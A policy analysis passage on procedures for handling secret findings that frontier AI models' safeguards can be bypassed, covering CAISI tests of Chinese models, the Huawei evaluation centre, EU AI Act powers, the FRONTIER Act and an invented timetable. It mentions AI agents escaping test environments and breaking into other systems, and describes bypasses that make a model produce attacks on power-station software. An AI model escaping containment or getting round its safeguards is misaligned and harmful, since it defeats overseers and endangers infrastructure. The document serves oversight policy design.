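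Outsiders can't fully check the comparison for Kimi K3 because the two institutes did not name the "most cyber-capable" US models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that those models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The institutes published their results on 23 July, before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Small differences between runs matter less than they seem to. For example, CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment gave it 24%.

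CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how capable DeepSeek V4 Pro was. By DeepSeek's figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI put the gap at about eight months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test, which made it unlikely that CAISI had set the model up badly. It had also chosen its tests before seeing the results. The two sides mostly differed over which tests to count, which readers can check because both published their scores.

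Private companies have tested Chinese models too. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). If a government exaggerated what such a model could do, firms like Irregular might contradict it.

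### Politics and the replies

CAISI's evaluations are open, but the centre isn't neutral. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's page under its new name, lists testing "adversary" systems and resisting foreign regulation of American technology among the centre's duties. A Chinese developer therefore has reason to doubt the choice of tests even if it accepts the scores.

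The software developer Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece" and argued there was no evidence of back doors, spyware or data theft. That is a fair criticism of officials' conclusions, but it doesn't refute the measured difference between 94% and 8%. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, and the best bypasses often made the model's answers to malicious requests less detailed.

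DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the Chinese government do not appear to have answered CAISI's findings in detail. Z.ai has acknowledged the general danger. In August it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). There is no public sign that CAISI's tests prompted the delay.

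In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on Chinese models with a classified annex. The committees drew partly on classified briefings, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They write in the public text that someone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Z.ai or any university laboratory can test that claim, but people without clearance can't test whatever the annex adds, and an American company deciding whether to stop using the model can't weigh it.

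Publishing a weakness also carries a risk, because it shows attackers which model to choose. That risk is fairly low for open-weight models, because attackers can run their own tests on them.

### The Huawei centre

For a decade, Britain took a middle course between trusting a foreign supplier and banning it. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, because Huawei's equipment was already in important British networks. The company paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. They could study Huawei's source code, look for flaws and discuss what they found with British intelligence.

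In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, led by a senior official from GCHQ and later by the head of the NCSC. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and government departments and British network operators also had seats. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The board published its findings every year from 2015.

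For the first three years, the board concluded that the centre had kept the risks to national security under control. In 2018 it offered "only limited assurance" of this. The 2019 report explained why in unusual detail. In one product for mobile networks, the staff had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed. With so many copies, engineers can easily patch one and miss another. The NCSC attributed such defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

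Huawei promised to spend $2 billion improving its engineering. In 2020, the board reported serious flaws in broadband equipment that had forced British operators to take extraordinary measures. Huawei fixed the flaws, but the fix introduced another major fault.

For most products, the centre couldn't confirm that the source code its staff had read matched the software running on British networks, because Huawei's process for building software from source code didn't give consistent results. It also couldn't predict whether the Chinese government would one day order Huawei to misuse its access. The inspectors found poor engineering, but no inspection result, good or bad, could have answered that question.

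Ministers made the final decision for a different reason. In January 2020 the British government let Huawei keep a limited role in 5G networks, but excluded it from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In May the US Commerce Department restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar components and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove any they already had by the end of 2027. Members of the governing party and the US government had been pressing for a ban for months, so the chip restrictions may not have been the only cause.

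A centre like Huawei's could work for AI models. Cleared British staff paid by an American developer could receive a secret bypass from GCHQ, reproduce it on the current model and tell the developer's engineers what to repair, as far as their clearances allowed. They would also need to confirm that the model they tested was the one customers used, a problem the Huawei centre never fully solved. The centre would have to report far more often than once a year.

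Huawei paid for its centre in Britain because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away has less to gain from a similar arrangement, and an American developer might need its own government's permission to join one. Still, the Huawei centre is good evidence that security-cleared staff on a vendor's payroll can publish damaging findings about it when an outside board supervises them.

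### The European Commission's questions and powers

European Union law lets officials demand evidence from a foreign developer. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews, as cited by The Next Web. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

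The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the model or its source code for the evaluation. A demand for information or access must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

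Anthropic received much less from the Commerce Department in June, when Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. But the European procedure deals mainly with evidence the developer holds, and may not cover the incidents that prompted the Commission's questions. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. The Commission could answer that this exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, and that a test stops being purely internal once an agent breaks into someone else's computer. No court has ruled on this question.

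The European Commission can't make the US government hand over a secret finding. Suppose US officials showed a classified bypass to a few cleared employees at Anthropic, and the Commission then asked the company to list every serious weakness it knew of. Those employees could be prosecuted in the US for disclosing the bypass, but the company could be fined in the EU for omitting it. The AI Act protects confidential information that developers submit, but it has no specific procedure for evidence that another country has classified. Anthropic would have to ask the US government for a summary it could share and hope that the Commission accepted it.

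## What procedure would handle the next disputed finding?

If US officials make another secret finding about a commercial model, no published procedure covers when to notify the developer, how to test the claim or how long a restriction may last. Since June 2026, think tanks, Anthropic and members of Congress have proposed ways to fill the gap. They disagree mainly about who should decide, whether the model stays online during the dispute, who has to prove the case and how much the public should learn.

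### Proposals from think tanks and developers

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a permanent process run by CAISI and the NSA. Their staff would receive each newly reported bypass, reproduce it along with variants, and try it on other developers' models. They would then rate its severity, share the result within the government and decide what to disclose publicly. The agencies would also meet developers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

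This would have supplied the official reproduction missing from the public record in June. But the plan sets no deadlines and gives the developer no right to see the finding or reply to it. It also assigns the NSA to rate bypasses that the agency might want to keep for its own use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants the government to have the legal power to block AI models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to aircraft, which need safety approval before they fly. Qualified third parties would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on those tests, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein notes that Amodei published this days before Lutnick's letter arrived.

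Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) offers several forms of that protection. An agency might have to sue to restrict a model, and any emergency restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Under another option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's conclusion that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

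Under that last option, officials would have to persuade an independent evaluator before they could restrict a model. Someone other than the accuser would then have examined the finding before the developer faced restrictions. But an evaluator without a security clearance couldn't read a classified finding, and a real danger might go unaddressed while officials looked for one who could.

Developers could also write the standard themselves and ask governments to adopt it. Anthropic hopes that its draft severity scale and its promises to the government will form the basis of industry-wide rules. The developer would match its response to the severity level. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This approach is probably the fastest, because a developer can change a hosted model without waiting for a hearing, but it leaves the developer judging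 its own product.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to the government restricting released software in this way at all. It argues that export controls work for goods with serial numbers and storage sites that inspectors can visit. A hosted model has neither, and an American user can forward its answers abroad. R Street regards flaws in AI models as routine problems to be patched. It also warns that any later administration could use the same kind of order against a company it found inconvenient, without having to show actual harm.

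R Street's criticism of export controls is persuasive, but its comparison with routine patching is less so. A serious bypass of a model's safeguards can endanger hospitals or power stations while the developer works on a fix, and R Street suggests no procedure for that period.

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026), written for the Center for Data Innovation, suggests that officials describe the bypass to the developer in confidence and give it a fixed time to patch its safeguards. They would escalate only if the repair failed or there was a credible risk of catastrophe. Before restricting an American hosted model, they would have to show that open-weight or foreign models couldn't already do the same thing. In June, this rule would have required the government to make the comparison Anthropic made afterwards.

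Maldonado thinks the administration could adopt such rules without waiting for Congress. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that legislation would be better because it would also bind the next administration.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed procedure is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9925) that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It grew out of their longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but opposed it as written because it would override too many state laws. The new bill would override fewer and add an emergency power to restrict models.

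Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The procedure has three stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip that notice if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. The order has to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, and it lapses after 45 days at most.
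2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer gets "all information on which the Secretary relied", and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on the basis of a new finding. The department publishes final orders and explains any redactions. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

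Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received reasons, evidence and an expiry date. But courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the government could impose and lift a similar order without a judge considering the evidence. The Secretary who issued the order would also choose the hearing officer.

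The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out export controls for the gravest dangers but perhaps not for smaller ones. Nothing published about Amazon's bypass suggests a danger to 50 lives. Officials who cited a lesser risk, or the "diversion risks" that Lutnick mentioned in June, could argue that section 8 didn't apply and use export controls again.

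The bill is also unclear about the baseline for judging a bypass. It excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't rely on this exclusion by making Anthropic's main argument, that rival AI models give the same answers. Another part of the definition covers only help with weapons "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a freely downloadable model makes such help publicly available.

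Some dangerous models might fall outside the bill. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's framework starts at 10^25 operations for developers above a certain size. It suggests switching later to a test of capabilities, because developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

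*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill gives Commerce no money and no power to demand documents, and does not require the Secretary to act on a report. Commerce would have to rely on what developers volunteer and on other agencies' findings, some of them secret.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no public sign that Congress has passed the act since.

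### Where the proposals differ

R Street offers no procedure of its own. The others compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who decides? | Does the model stay available? | Who must prove the case? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | CAISI and the NSA assess; the plan doesn't name who orders a remedy | Depends on severity | Not specified | Whatever officials judge safe |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, or a court if the agency has to sue | Usually, with temporary limits in an emergency | The agency, if it has to sue | Risk reports and outside reviews, with redactions |
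| Industry standard | The developer | Usually, during the repair | Not specified | Depends on the developer's terms |
| Maldonado | Regulators, with a right of appeal | Yes, unless catastrophe is a credible risk | The government | The rules, but not the bypass |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A provisional order can suspend it for 45 days | The Secretary | Final orders, with explained redactions |

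Whether the model should stay online during the dispute is the hardest of these points to settle, because either default can do serious harm. Leaving it online exposes other people to attacks if the officials are right, and taking it offline deprives hospitals and businesses of a product they use over an unproved claim if the officials are wrong. A short expiry date limits both harms, because officials can act first on incomplete evidence but lose the restriction unless they prove their case within days. Forty-five days is too long, since a prepared team can test a bypass of a hosted model in less than a week.

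The burden of proof should rest on the government whenever it holds the evidence. A developer can't disprove a technique it hasn't seen.

### An illustrated procedure

The following example combines parts of these proposals with existing practices. The company, model and finding are invented, and no government has adopted this timetable.

Suppose a company called Larkfield offers a hosted model, Harbor 3, and NSA testers find a way to get it to write working attacks on the software that controls power stations. The NSA classifies the technique because it came from a tool the agency uses for other work.

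| Deadline | Step | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Intake: the NSA sends CAISI a written report, and CAISI assigns it a reference number | Software flaw reports and CVE numbers |
| 6 hours | Notice: CAISI tells Larkfield which version has the problem and what kind of output it produced | Private notice to vendors in coordinated disclosure |
| 24 hours | Releasable summary: the NSA describes the behaviour to block | The intelligence agencies' deadline for urgent tearlines |
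| Day 3 | Joint reproduction: CAISI and Larkfield test the technique together | The nuclear security agency's tests with Anthropic |
| Day 4 | Severity rating: CAISI sets a level and records both sides' scores | Anthropic's draft scale and the CNAS axes |
| Day 4 | Interim measures: any restriction lasts seven days unless a reviewer extends it | The staged return of Mythos 5 in June |
| Day 11 | Outside review: someone independent of the NSA and Commerce examines the evidence | Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
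| Day 45 | Publication: CAISI releases an account without the technique | CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and the GAO's redacted report |

The summary lets Larkfield search its records and start on a temporary block. By day 3, two Larkfield engineers with security clearances have joined CAISI's testers in a closed facility. They run the technique on the current version of Harbor 3 with its normal safeguards, and the technique works in 20 of 40 attempts. The best open-weight model succeeds in 4 of 40.

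Both sides now accept that the bypass exists but still disagree about its severity. Larkfield rates it CJS-2, arguing that a patient attacker can already succeed with the open-weight model. The NSA rates it CJS-4, reasoning that a more reliable tool is much more dangerous because every failed attack on a power station might alert the defenders. CAISI settles on CJS-3 and does not yet publish either score.

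At that level, Harbor 3 stays online, but Larkfield limits work on industrial control software to customers whose identity it has checked. A CJS-4 rating would have restricted the whole model to trusted partners, and a CJS-1 rating would have required only closer monitoring.

The reviewer is a retired judge with a security clearance and a technical adviser. The reviewer should be independent of Commerce as well as the NSA, because Commerce might order a restriction and CAISI is part of Commerce. The NSA has to show the reviewer that the bypass still works and that a narrower measure wouldn't be enough. It shows both, and the reviewer extends the restriction by 14 days. Larkfield finishes a new safety classifier on day 20, CAISI tests it, and the restriction ends on day 22. On day 45, CAISI publishes the success rates, both sides' scores and the measures taken.

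If officials had started this procedure on 12 June 2026, CAISI would have rated Amazon's bypass by 16 June, ten days before the government first eased its controls. The timetable works only if the testing agreement, the comparison models and the cleared engineers are in place beforehand. A small developer may have no cleared engineers, and would then need a neutral examiner to run the technique.

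### A source that officials cannot reveal

A sealed test of the technique would protect most sources, but sometimes even that is too risky. Testing the model also can't confirm a secret finding that is a forecast, such as a report that a hostile group is about to discover the bypass.

The reviewer would then have to read the intelligence and question the people who produced it. Larkfield would receive only a description of the behaviour to block, and the reviewer's technical adviser would have to check the repair. The developer still couldn't contest the evidence itself. But the procedure would limit the harm from a mistake, because the restriction would end after seven days unless the reviewer found the evidence convincing.

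The FRONTIER Act doesn't resolve this problem because its hearing rules make no exception for classified information. The Secretary might therefore have to choose between disclosing a secret and giving up the order. Prosecutors faced a similar choice over the FBI's browser exploit and dropped their case. A Secretary who wanted to keep both the secret and the order might claim to have relied only on the unclassified evidence, and the developer would struggle to disprove that.

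### A bypass that criminals already use

Three days is too long to wait for a joint test if criminals are using the bypass to attack hospitals. The NSA should give Larkfield the technique itself with the first notice, since the criminals already have it. Larkfield can then close the accounts involved and block a wide range of related requests the same day. Some legitimate customers will lose access to useful functions, but the company can narrow the block after testing.

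Investigators may want to delay the repair so they can watch the criminals. They should have to persuade the reviewer within a day, and the delay should last no more than 48 hours, because other people could be harmed in the meantime.

Officials might also claim criminal use just to skip the earlier steps. To prevent this, the procedure could require them to give the developer at least one verifiable detail, such as the time of a request or the account that sent it. A developer that keeps recent usage records could check it within hours.

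### A model whose weights are public

If Harbor 3 were an open-weight model, most of the interim measures would fail. Larkfield could repair its own hosted version and warn other companies that run the model, but it couldn't recall downloaded copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else with a copy could keep using it.

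Maldonado therefore argues that any required evaluation should come before publication. Z.ai showed with GLM-5.3 that a developer can make time for testing then.

CAISI should send its early warnings to defenders of likely targets, such as power companies and the makers of their control software. These defenders need to know which attacks the model makes easier, but not how to bypass its safeguards. The 45-day deadline would give them time to prepare before the public account appeared, and the reviewer could extend it if they were still installing repairs. They could use the severity rating to decide how urgently to act, and other developers could use it to see how much attackers could already do without their models.
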